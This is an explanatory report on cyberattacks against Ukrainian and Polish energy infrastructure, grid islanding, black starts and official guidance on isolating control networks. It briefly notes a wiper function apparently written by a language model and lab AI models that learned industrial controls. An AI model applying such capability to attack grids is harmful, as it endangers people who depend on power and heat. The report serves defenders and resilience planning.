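On the morning of 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, an attacker began destroying equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, says the targets were the normally unstaffed substations that connect each farm to the grid. The attacker broke the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and command the substations remotely, along with other communication equipment. SecurityWeek reported that some of the devices were beyond repair.

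The farms lost remote control but kept generating electricity, because the turbines and panels did not need instructions from the grid operator and the attacker did not try to stop them. CERT Polska thinks the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation, but the Polish grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped. In two cases, however, the attacker also shut down relays that protect the equipment against faults, succeeding on a small scale where an attack near Kyiv had failed in 2016.

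The attacker also entered a large combined heat and power plant, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and tried to wipe its computers. Security software had placed decoy files on the machines and stopped the wiper when it began altering those files. By then the wiper was running on more than 100 machines. The attacker released a second version the same day, but it also failed, and the plant's heat supply was not interrupted.

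A Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's finding about the farms does not support fears of a national collapse. But the minister's figure matches the number of customers served by the large heat plant, where the attack came closer to disrupting service.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed that the attack had also stopped machinery. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attacker halted the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked staff out of them with a new password. The attacker had reached the plant from one of the wind farms, which was still generating normally, through a private mobile data network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator.

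The plant was undergoing maintenance, and staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. According to CERT Polska, the attack on the control systems came at about 7:00 that morning and recovery started at about 7:30. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* puts the start of recovery about two hours after the attack, counting from the attacker's first activity at around 5:30. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

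The staff recovered without knowing they had been attacked, which illustrates NIST's distinction between withstanding an attack and detecting it. But the attacker stayed in the network until about 10:10 and could have tried again. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. It investigated only because it knew about the other attacks that day.

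The sign of AI use came from a manufacturing company that the same attacker hit on 29 December. CERT Polska found a file-wiping script there and concluded that a language model had probably written one of its functions, partly because the comments in the code made no sense. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

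Investigators disagreed at first about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska named a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group. A formal attribution to the FSB followed in July 2026, though CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

### The attacks compared

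| Attack | What the attackers compromised | What still worked | How long the outage lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Control systems at three distribution companies, links to substations, some backup power | Switches that crews could work on site | About 3 hours at Kyivoblenergo, up to 6 hours overall | Crews working by hand |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | One transmission substation near Kyiv | Protective relays, because the attack on them failed | About an hour | Operators switched the power back on |
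| Ukraine, April 2022 | A regional energy company | Most or all of the supply | None, or a temporary loss at nine substations | Defenders detected the attack |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | A substation control system, then office computers | The control system escaped the wiper | "Temporary", with no figure | Unknown |
| Poland, wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Remote control and communications at 30 or more sites | Generation | None | No outage to end |
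| Poland, large heat plant, December 2025 | Administrator accounts, some computers and servers | Heat supply | None | Security software stopped the wiper |
| Poland, smaller heat plant, December 2025 | Controllers of a steam turbine and water treatment | Heat and electricity supply to customers | Short, and only inside the plant | Staff reloaded the controllers from backups |

### Did manual operation save Ukraine?

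The common conclusion that manual operation saved Ukraine's grid is largely right for the 2015 attack. Once the communication devices stopped working, nobody could close the breakers from the control room. Without people on site to close them by hand, customers would have had no power until the companies replaced the devices. That could have taken weeks, since operations were still constrained two months later.

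Manual operation explains much less of how the other attacks turned out. In 2016 the operators restored the supply themselves, but their relays still worked only because the attackers had failed to disable them. Detection limited the April 2022 attack, and what ended the October outage is unknown. The Polish farms kept generating without anyone's help. The large heat plant relied on security software, and the smaller one on backups that someone had to be there to load.

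The three companies attacked in 2015 had modern remote control but had also kept the means to operate by hand. Their ability to do so is also commonly attributed to older, primitive equipment, but according to E-ISAC, they had automated their distribution systems, which made them attractive targets because an attacker could open breakers at many substations remotely. A new substation can have hand controls too, if its owner pays for them.

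Outdated software also made one of the attacks easier. The control software that Sandworm used in October 2022 was so old that its maker no longer supported it. By default, it left on a feature that newer versions had turned off since 2014.

Ukrainian crews may also have had more practice. In its 2016 investigation, E&E News wrote of "frequent blackouts in a poor country", and crews that restore power often are probably faster at it. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. E-ISAC called the Ukrainian response impressive but did not compare it with the response to an ordinary outage, so we cannot tell how much the practice helped.

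### Attackers' mistakes and limits

There is better evidence that the attackers made mistakes. Besides the failed relay attack in 2016 and the poorly coordinated wiper in 2022, there were several in Poland. When the automated attack on a farm failed at one device, it didn't continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network. At the smaller heat plant, the attacker couldn't reach some of the motor drives, probably because of incomplete reconnaissance. Defenders can't rely on such errors, which attackers can correct.

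The attackers may also have chosen to do less damage than they could have. In 2015 they cut off customers for a few hours, but no one has reported that they destroyed transformers or generators. In Poland they destroyed communication equipment at the farms but left the turbines running. The effects alone don't show whether they were sending a warning or testing a method, or whether they lacked the skill to go further.

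Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues more generally that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation tends to lose some of the other two. A fast attack, for example, is likely to do less damage or be harder to control. He examines Russia's operations against Ukraine and concludes that these limits left them with little strategic value. The 2015 attack fits this well, since it took more than six months of preparation and left customers without power for a few hours.

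The October 2022 attack fits less well. Proska and colleagues think Sandworm may have developed its method of attacking the control system in as little as two months, and that the operation was simpler than those in 2015 and 2016. Maschmeyer (2024) still finds most wartime cyber operations inconsequential but counts the 2022 grid sabotage among the exceptions.

AI could loosen these limits. In 2015, several people had to learn three different control systems and then work the breakers remotely. The number of companies they could attack at once depended on how many people they had and how much each of them knew. Industroyer removed the need for a person at each screen, but someone still had to build it for the equipment it would attack. AI agents that can learn unfamiliar control systems, as Booz Allen's models did in the laboratory, might operate the breakers and tailor the malware at many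 companies at once. No known attack on a grid has worked this way. But the outages in Ukraine may have been short partly because skilled attackers were scarce, which would make them less reassuring to grid owners.

### Could a highly automated grid do the same?

The Polish farms provide part of the answer. They were automated and unstaffed, but avoided an outage because they could keep generating without the link to the grid operator. If the attacker had also stopped the turbines, crews might have had to travel to 30 sites in the snow to restart them, though the rest of the grid could have covered the loss in the meantime.

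A distribution company that loses its substations is in a harder position. Breakers opened by an attacker stay open until someone closes them, and if remote control isn't working, crews have to go to each substation to do it. Kyivoblenergo restored 30 substations in about three hours. With the same number of crews working at the same pace, restoring 300 would take about 30 hours. An automated company may well have fewer crews for its size, since needing fewer of them is one way automation saves money.

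Tonkin points out that the basic design of power systems hasn't changed in the ten years since the first attack, and that operators still need to control the grid from dispatch centres. E-ISAC saw nothing specific to Ukraine in the attackers' methods but cautioned that the effects could differ in other countries. E&E News reported that, seven months after the attack, US officials were still trying to work out whether the larger and more sophisticated North American grid was equally vulnerable.

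The Ukrainian attacks show that a company with automated distribution can fall back on its crews for an evening. The largest attack involved a few dozen substations and ended within hours, so the attacks don't show whether a company could do the same across a whole country, or for the weeks it might take to replace hundreds of damaged devices. That depends on how many people it still employs who know the equipment and can reach it.

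## Islanding a power grid

Islanding means running part of a power grid on its own generation after it has lost its connection to the rest. A town with its own power station might then not have to wait for crews to restore the whole country's grid. The operator opens breakers on the lines between the town and the rest of the grid, or protective equipment opens them automatically. Isolating the control computers from other networks is a separate step, and an intruder in the town's SCADA system is still there after the breakers open.

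A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generators have to produce what customers use from moment to moment. While the town is connected to a large grid, thousands of generators share the work of correcting any mismatch. After separation, the town's own machines have to correct it in very little time.

### How fast frequency falls

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and large generators spin in step with that frequency. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, protective equipment disconnects generators to save them from damage, which makes the shortage worse.

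The frequency initially changes at this rate, in hertz per second:

**f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)**

- f0 is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Europe.
- ΔP is the difference between generation and demand in megawatts (MW). In a shortfall, the frequency falls.
- H is the inertia constant in seconds, meaning how long the spinning machines could supply their full rated power from their motion alone.
- S is the machines' total rated capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close enough to megawatts for this purpose.

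Suppose a 50 Hz island has 100 MVA of machines, an inertia constant of 4 seconds and a 20 MW shortfall. Its frequency falls at 50 × 20 / (2 × 4 × 100), or 1.25 Hz per second, and reaches 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

The formula contains a 2 because the energy in a spinning machine depends on the square of its speed. The machines in the example hold 4 × 100 = 400 megawatt-seconds of energy. In 0.8 seconds, the shortfall takes 16 megawatt-seconds, or 4% of that energy, while the speed drops by only 2%.

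Inertia is lower where solar panels and batteries replace heavy turbines. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) estimates that inertia in Spain and Portugal was 2.19 to 2.69 seconds on the day of the April 2025 Iberian blackout.

 With the lower figure, the example island would pass 49 Hz in less than half a second.

The table applies the formula to the example and to a real case. In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Russian-controlled grid and ran as an island before joining the continental European grid. *Baltic Power Systems Synchronisation with Continental Europe* (Kutjuns, 2025) gives the demand, generation and stored energy at the moment of separation, but the 400 MW loss is invented.

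| Case | Stored energy (H × S) | Shortfall | Initial fall | Time to lose 1 Hz at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example island | 400 MW-seconds | 20 MW | 1.25 Hz per second | 0.8 seconds |
| Same island, inertia constant of 2.19 seconds | 219 MW-seconds | 20 MW | 2.28 Hz per second | 0.44 seconds |
| Same island, nearly balanced | 400 MW-seconds | 1 MW | 0.06 Hz per second | 16 seconds |
| Baltic states at separation | 30,742 MW-seconds | 4 MW | 0.003 Hz per second | About 5 minutes |
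| Baltic states after losing a 400 MW plant | 30,742 MW-seconds | 400 MW | 0.33 Hz per second | About 3 seconds |

The Baltic operators prepared for the separation by adding inertia. They had six synchronous condensers in service, heavy spinning machines that burn no fuel and generate no power. Based on their planned ratings, they could have supplied more than a third of the stored energy. The island ran for about 29 hours, and the Council of the EU (2025) reported that the tests did not affect consumers.

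### From separation to reconnection

Suppose the example island is using 80 MW and generating 60 MW when its lines to the main grid open. It loses the 20 MW that those lines were supplying. In a planned separation, operators avoid this shortfall by first raising local generation until almost nothing flows across the boundary, as the Baltic operators did. An unplanned separation can happen at any level of imports. *Initial analysis of the impact of the Ukrainian power grid synchronization* (Böttcher, Rydin Gorjão and colleagues, 2022) describes how a cascade of line failures split the continental European grid into three pieces in 2006.

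The governors respond first. These controllers let more steam or water into a generator when it slows down. On the continental grid, they start responding within seconds once the frequency leaves a small band around 50 Hz, and their response grows with the frequency error. That is fast enough for a grid of more than 600 gigawatts (GW), where a 20 MW shortfall hardly matters, but the example island has only 0.8 seconds to respond.

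Automatic load shedding has to cover the gap, because the frequency falls too fast for an operator to choose which customers to disconnect. Relays around the island measure the frequency and disconnect groups of customers when it falls below set levels. If they disconnect 12 MW at 49 Hz, the shortfall drops to 8 MW and the fall slows to 0.5 Hz per second. If they disconnect another 8 MW at 48.8 Hz, generation matches demand and the fall stops. These settings are invented, and the example leaves out delays. At the original rate of fall, the frequency would drop another quarter of a hertz in the 0.2 seconds that a relay and breaker might take to act.

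Rooftop solar panels make it harder to choose which streets to disconnect. A suburb that uses 5 MW and generates 7 MW is supplying the island, so disconnecting it increases the shortage by 2 MW. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that current schemes often disconnect such areas, and that European investigators recommend blocking the disconnection when power is flowing out of an area.

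Once the frequency is steady, a slower control brings it back to 50 Hz, and operators reconnect customers as spare generation allows. The island must also keep enough in reserve to survive losing another generator. Green Deal Ukraina's *Holding the Grid*, a 2026 study of Ukraine's wartime grid, finds that stability depends less on total installed capacity than on resources that can respond quickly. A large power station that takes hours to change its output is little help in the first few seconds.

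To rejoin the main grid, operators match the island's frequency and voltage to the main grid's, wait until the two voltage waves line up, and then close the breaker between them. Closing it when the waves are out of step can send a surge through the machines and damage them.

All of this depends on the local devices working as intended, which is in doubt when a breach is assumed. An attacker who lowers the relays' trip settings can prevent load shedding, and one who raises them can black out customers unnecessarily. There isn't time to refer the decision to a trusted control centre. Leaving it to local devices avoids depending on a long-distance network, but identical relays share the same weaknesses.

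### Starting again without outside power

If the island collapses, it needs a black start, which means restarting without power from another grid. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with a unit that can start itself, such as a hydro plant or a diesel generator, and use it to energize a line to a larger station. They reconnect customers in small blocks because each block pulls the frequency down. Later, they join the restored areas together.

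Batteries and solar panels can help restart a dead grid if they have the right inverters, the electronics that connect them to an alternating-current grid. As *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) explains, a grid-following inverter tracks an existing voltage wave and feeds current into it. A dead grid has no wave to track, but a grid-forming inverter can create the voltage and frequency itself, and grid-following inverters can then join.

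*Grid Edge Intelligence-Assisted Model Predictive Framework for Black Start of Distribution Systems* (2025) proposes using several grid-forming batteries to start separate small grids, then synchronizing them so that they can share energy. It limits how far and how fast the frequency may move each time customers are added. It also relies on messages between the utility and equipment in customers' homes, so that channel would need protection during an attack too.

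### Ukraine and Moldova, 2022

On 24 February 2022, Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned 72-hour test. Russia invaded a few hours later. Ukraine's grid never reconnected to them, and it ran as an island together with Moldova's for almost three weeks.

Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then Ukrenergo's chief executive, told European Pravda that experts and politicians had warned that Ukraine's power system could not run alone for long (*Ukrenergo CEO*, 2022). During the fighting over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, operators had to disconnect two reactors from the grid within 10 minutes, but he said they kept the frequency stable.

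Kudrytskyi was describing his own company's performance, but later events fit his account. Ukrenergo asked for an emergency link to the continental European grid on 27 February, and Moldova's operator asked a day later. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022) that its members completed the link on 16 March. They had worked on the project since 2017 and went ahead before all the planned upgrades were finished, taking extra measures against risks including cyberattacks. Böttcher and colleagues compared four weeks of frequency data from before and after the link and found only small changes, with slightly more fluctuation.

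The island had advantages that a town would lack. Ukraine has one of Europe's largest power systems, and Kudrytskyi said it had enough reserves to replace any one nuclear plant. The war had also cut consumption by 35%, which left more generation to spare. The malware attack on a regional energy company came in April, after the link, so the three weeks are better evidence of how an island runs under bombardment than of how it runs with an intruder in its controls.

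While Ukraine's grid was joined to Russia's, a blackout that Russia caused in Ukraine could have spread into Russia. IEEE Spectrum's *How Russia Sent Ukraine Racing Into the "Energy Eurozone"* argues that islanding removed this restraint and left Ukraine more exposed to attack, including by hackers. The link to Europe then gave Ukraine access to up to 2 GW of imports and the steadying effect of a grid with more than 20 times its generation. Ukraine had used islanding to move from one large grid to another, and it was eager to reconnect.

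### Plum Island: a black start with attackers still inside

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, tested the harder case of restarting a grid while attackers are still at work. Its RADICS programme ran from 2016 to 2020 and built miniature substations on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises in which utility staff and researchers worked together to restore power while a red team attacked.

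The teams had to build a "crank path", in which one utility starts itself and then powers the next. In the November 2018 scenario, the country had been without power for weeks (Defense One, 2018). The teams could supply a critical site only by routing power to it, one substation at a time, from a utility that was still running, and they had to keep that utility free of malware. The exercise used live 13.2-kilovolt lines. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, told E&E News (*Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*) that the organizers would let the teams make progress and "then we beat them back down".

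False readings were one of the main difficulties. Weiss explained that if a screen shows that a dead substation has power, nobody will try to restore it, and the area beyond it may stay dark too. One team therefore built a sensor that picks up the radio signals a controller gives off and compares them with those it gives off when running its normal software, so the sensor doesn't rely on anything the controller reports. The sensor wasn't ready for field conditions in its first exercise, but by the last exercise, in October 2020, defenders were using its alerts.

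In that final exercise, utility and National Guard staff ran the tools themselves. DARPA counts this as a success and says the tools caught threats, but it doesn't say how long restoration took or how often it failed. It also reports that grid devices still had no built-in way for investigators to extract evidence of an intrusion, and that a utility that lost its control software could spend weeks rebuilding its models of the grid by hand. DARPA funded a prototype that could build these models in minutes on a laptop.

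RADICS shows that utility crews can practise a black start against a live opponent. The Energy Department has continued the training under the name Liberty Eclipse, according to Idaho National Laboratory. But the test grid had only three utilities and a handful of substations, and the programme ended before AI agents could attack industrial equipment on their own. RADICS didn't test what happens when an attacker can return to every restored substation within minutes.

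### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Restoring power in Spain and Portugal was a full-scale test without an attacker. Both mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Rising voltage had caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the schemes were meant to correct a shortage of generation, but the problem was excess voltage. More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more of it. The frequency formula therefore describes only one way an island can fail.

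ENTSO-E (2025) published an early timeline of the recovery:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | France re-energizes a first line into Spain |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco to Spain returns |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro plants begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants start after earlier failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line between Spain and Portugal returns |
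| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

By 7:00 the next morning, 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

Local black starts were much less successful than help from neighbours. Power Magazine reports that attempts failed in six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, which then had to wait for power from adjoining zones. Some units did not start, and some islands became unstable because solar and wind generation that nobody could control reconnected automatically. Voice communications failed at distribution companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working.

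This is strong evidence for the objection that an island gives up the support of the wider grid. Red Eléctrica called the interconnection "crucial" to the recovery. It was also arguing for more interconnection, but the timeline supports its claim. France was sending power 11 minutes after the collapse, while Portugal waited more than three and a half hours for its first successful black start. An attack that blacked out France too would have left Spain to restart with only Morocco's help and its own hydro plants.

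The same blackout shows why a grid needs to be able to separate. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the lines to France opened automatically, which kept the collapse from spreading across Europe. Staying connected to the wider grid is worthwhile until that grid becomes the source of the trouble, and an operator may have only seconds to recognize when it has. It therefore makes sense to prepare for islanding but stay connected in normal operation.

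The investigators recommended realistic tests of black start and island operation every three years. They also recommended that operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't rely on public networks. Both would help after a cyberattack, and the failed starts in Spain and Portugal suggest that it is risky to rely on a black start that hasn't been tested recently.

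### Microgrids as targets

A microgrid is a small grid, perhaps for a hospital or a military base, that has its own generation and can run connected to the main grid or alone. Ukraine is building larger versions for whole regions. *Ukraine's Energy Sector in April 2026* (Riabtsev and Omelchenko, 2026) describes regional plans to keep power systems working both as part of the national grid and as islands. Generation spread over many sites is harder to destroy with missiles, but it may be easier to hack.

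Microgrids with little spinning machinery depend on fast digital control, so a false command or reading can affect the physical system almost immediately. *A Novel Quantum Augmented Framework to Improve Microgrid Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that false sensor data can lead a controller to run the wrong generators or cut off the wrong customers. *Targeted Power System Frequency Attack via the Selection of Maliciously Controlled Inverters* (2026) examines how an attacker might disturb the power system's frequency by choosing which inverters to take over.

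AI data centres give attackers another target, because their microgrids have to match a computing load that software controls. An attacker who can't reach the generators might still upset the balance between supply and demand by changing how much power the computers draw. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who interfere with both the computing and the inverters.

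Some real attacks on inverters have been less ambitious. *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which attackers hijacked Contec's SolarView equipment to commit financial fraud.

The number of generators matters less than whether one attack can reach many of them. An island with 100 generators of 1 MW each can easily withstand losing one. But if 60 of them take commands from the same online platform, an attacker who captures the platform controls 60 MW, which is more than enough to collapse the example island. Like the Polish wind and solar farms, a microgrid's inverters could keep running without outside instructions if their owner gives them safe local settings and restricts who can change them.

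### When the attacker opens the breaker

An attacker might also cause the separation. Opening the lines requires control of only a few breakers, or of the measurements that trigger them. The Baltic operators separated when their shortfall was 4 MW, but an attacker would wait for a cold evening when the island was importing as much power as it could.

*A Connectively Stable and Robust DAPI Control Scheme for Islanded Networks* (2025) simulates an intruder who has full access to the control network of several linked microgrids and cuts one microgrid's electrical and communication links to the others. The frequency and voltage of the rest shift only slightly. In a second simulation, a microgrid separates physically but the communication links continue as if it were still connected, so the controllers act on false information about the grid. The paper proposes a control method meant to keep the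 remaining network stable in such cases. The results are encouraging for small disturbances, but they are little guide to how an island would respond if it suddenly lost a quarter of its supply.

An operator who fears an attack can run more local generation and import less, so that a forced separation does little harm. If the example island imports 1 MW when the breaker opens, its frequency takes about 16 seconds to fall by 1 Hz (see the table of frequency rates), and its governors can probably compensate. If it imports 20 MW, it depends entirely on load shedding. Reducing imports costs money every day it continues, so it suits a period of high alert better than ordinary operation.

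In Ukraine, only the distribution operator can order an energy island to separate, and only in an emergency. Interfax-Ukraine reports that the country's energy regulator has drafted changes to allow separation in more cases because of continuing Russian attacks. Wider authority to separate would let a town act before a failing grid blacked it out, but each additional person or device that can open the breaker gives an attacker another target to impersonate or capture.

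## Disconnecting and rebuilding control networks

Islanding separates a town's power lines from the rest of the grid, but the computers that control them may still be linked to offices, suppliers and the internet. Isolation disconnects vital control systems from all other networks while they keep running, so an outside attacker cannot send them commands. It does not remove anything the attacker has already left inside, so owners also need to be able to rebuild the systems from copies known to be clean.

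The main official advice on disconnecting and rebuilding control networks comes from a set of documents called CI Fortify (CI means critical infrastructure). The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published the first in October 2025. *CI Fortify* uses the US company Colonial Pipeline as an example of why operators need to be able to run control networks separately from office networks. In 2021, a breach of Colonial's office network led the company to shut down 8,850 km of fuel pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. If Colonial had been able to run the pipeline while cut off from its offices, it might have kept the fuel moving.

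### How long to last alone

The Australian agency asks operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months without interrupting critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely. In April 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adopted an isolation period of "up to 3 months" in its *Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative*.

CISA modelled its May 2026 version on the Australian advice but asks for "weeks to months" of isolation. It is also more pessimistic, telling operators to assume that, in a conflict, their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers "will have some access to the OT network", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Operators who accept this can't rely on isolation to keep attackers out and have to plan the rebuild at the same time.

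None of this is compulsory in the United States, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) predicts that regulators, insurers and courts will measure operators against it after an incident. The prediction is reasonable, although Crowell is a law firm with a commercial interest in making it.

A water works can get through a weekend on the chlorine in its tanks and the staff on its rota, but a plan for three months also has to cover deliveries, relief crews and working software licences. The Australian agency doesn't explain why it chose three months, and some services may fail much sooner. The Canadian centre asks operators to work out how long each service can last and where it would break down, which seems more useful than a single time period for everyone.

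### Separate equipment and the ability to disconnect

In July 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's guide *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*.

Physical separation means that the control network shares no active equipment with any other network. It has its own switches, routers and servers, and nobody can control its backup power from a less critical network. Isolation is the ability to disconnect from other networks and keep operating. A water works might have its own equipment throughout but get its pumping schedule each morning from a forecasting service in the cloud. Its network is physically separate except for that one link, which staff can easily unplug, but the works can't run in isolation until someone on site can write the schedule.

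A plant with the opposite problem could write its own schedule, but its office email and pump commands run through the same switch, so it can't pull any cable without losing the pumps. The joint guide therefore makes physical separation a prerequisite for physical isolation.

Neither requires a permanent air gap, a complete absence of connections. CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) explains that CISA wants operators to be able to disconnect in a controlled way when they need to. The rest of the time, they keep the benefits of being connected.

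The joint guide sets out six steps:

1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that can deliver the critical service.
2. Identify the critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and set a target for what they must receive, for example in megawatts or gallons a day.
3. Group the systems by how critical they are and how exposed they are to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities, and mark where to cut.
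5. Build the separation and the points of isolation.
6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The second step suits some sectors better than others. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting head, told CyberScoop that energy and transport companies can prioritise one load or cargo over another, while water systems aren't necessarily designed to favour particular customers. A water utility's target for the hospital may depend on which valves its crews can close elsewhere in town.

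### Five stages for a transmission company

The joint guide illustrates the last step with a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages. The stages in this table come from the guide, but the effects and triggers are invented examples.

| Stage | What the company disconnects | Effect on its work | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Engineers drive in to make changes | A government warning about attacks on the sector |
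| 2 | Remote access to OT from computers on its own premises | Engineers use terminals inside the control network | A break-in at a similar company |
| 3 | All links between OT and its other networks | Office staff lose live data about the grid | An intruder on the office network |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to other organizations' OT | Some exchanges with neighbouring grids move to voice calls | An intruder at a neighbouring grid company |
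| 5 | Every remaining link to OT and vital systems | Operators coordinate with the wider grid by voice | A breaker command that nobody can explain |

Earlier attacks show what each stage might stop. The attackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 entered the control networks through the power companies' remote-access connections, which the first stage would have closed. CISA's red team reached the edge of a water utility's control network from its office network, a route that the second and third stages would cut. But the attacker who stopped a steam turbine at a Polish heat plant came in from a wind farm, over a mobile data network that both sites used. A company could complete the first three stages and still leave a path like that open. The guide requires a graduated plan to end in total isolation of the most vital systems.

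The agencies differ on how early to start disconnecting. The Australian agency wants operators to close some paths as the threat rises, before an incident. TechRound reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly wants operators to be able to adopt a more defensive posture quickly if the threat escalates. The Canadian centre calls isolation a last resort for when all other defences fail. These positions are compatible if "last resort" refers to the fifth stage, since closing remote access for a week is a much smaller step than cutting every link.

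A company that waits for proof of an intruder may run out of time. In the laboratory, Booz Allen's AI models reached industrial controls in less time than many companies would need to convene a management committee. The joint guide therefore calls for deciding in advance what will trigger action, and the Canadian centre says the people who must act should already have the authority to do so. A shift supervisor who can order the fifth stage without further approval will sometimes do so because of a false alarm. That costs much less than stopping the plant would, provided the plant can run while disconnected.

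Staff also have to check that the control network is disconnected and stays that way. The guide recommends inspecting routing tables, which network devices use to decide where to send traffic, for any remaining path between the control network and outside networks. Monitoring tools can also regularly try to reach the control network from outside and alert staff if they succeed. Without ongoing checks, a contractor could plug in a modem weeks later and undo the isolation without anyone noticing.

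### What stops working when the cable comes out

Control systems tend to depend on office systems in ways that nobody notices while both are running. A common example is a control room workstation that checks passwords against a directory on the office network. When the networks are disconnected, operators who are already logged in can keep working, but the next shift can't log in, so the disconnection plan fails within hours even though every pump and controller still works.

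Some problems appear only after a control network has been disconnected for a while. Control systems often get the time from a server elsewhere in the company or on the internet. If two devices lose that signal and drift by a second a day in opposite directions, their clocks will be three minutes apart after 90 days, and investigators won't easily be able to tell which of two events came first. Devices also prove their identity with digital certificates, which expire. If a plant's certificates each last a year and their expiry dates are evenly spread, about a quarter of them will expire during three months of isolation, so the plant needs its own way to renew them.

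The joint guide adds shared data storage, backup services and document systems to the list, along with physical servers that host both office and control software. Crowell & Moring note that CISA also warns of recovery procedures that need a licensing server. An engineer with a perfect copy of the control software and a new computer might find that the software won't start until it connects to the vendor's server over the internet.

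Operators also depend on suppliers. The guide expects operators in a crisis to compete for the same vendors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals. It recommends checking which contracts give priority support and, where possible, planning the first steps of recovery so that they don't need outside help.

James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, told CSO Online that operators can't plan to work without third parties until they can list them, and added, "Most operators can't." Elisity sells to this market and he gave no figures, but a saved connection file helped CISA's red team get as far as it did at the water utility. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends keeping a definitive record of OT systems and updating it with every change, which would eventually help.

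An operator can also find dependencies by disconnecting on a quiet day, with staff ready to reconnect, and seeing what stops. The joint guide recommends testing all the vital systems together, because testing one alone may not show how it depends on the others. These tests reveal which outside services the plant needs, but a forgotten modem that nobody needs could stay connected unnoticed, and an attacker could still use it. Finding the modem requires inspecting the site and its network traffic.

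The guide also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan. If the only copy is on the office network, the first stage that requires the plan may also cut off access to it.

### One-way links and software barriers

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A typical design has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. An isolated plant could use one to keep sending readings to the grid operator. Even an attacker who controlled the grid operator's computers couldn't send a command back through it.

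Many network protocols expect a reply, which a data diode blocks. The sending computer checks whether the receiver is ready and stops if no answer arrives. Engineers therefore have to install software on the plant's side to supply the expected answers, and software on the other side to reconstruct the data. The joint guide warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping these exchanges, and it tells operators to get expert help. A diode also cannot be used on links that must carry instructions into the plant.

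Virtual local area networks (VLANs) are a much cheaper way to separate traffic. One switch carries both office and control traffic, labels each piece of data with its network, and uses its settings to keep the two apart. An attacker who controls the switch can change those settings and connect the two networks. The attacker could do the same through the central software that many large companies use to manage their network equipment.

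The guide calls such measures "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim step towards physical or cryptographic separation. This seems right when a breach is assumed, because software barriers work only if the attacker has not reached the equipment that enforces them. An attacker cannot remotely reconnect an unplugged cable. But utilities can use VLANs on equipment they already own, and a utility with no separation is better off with them while it saves for new switches.

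### Services spread over many sites

A transmission company may have hundreds of substations, and disconnecting them from one another would leave the control room unable to control them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that complete physical isolation at each site may not be feasible for such companies, or for those that deliver services over the internet.

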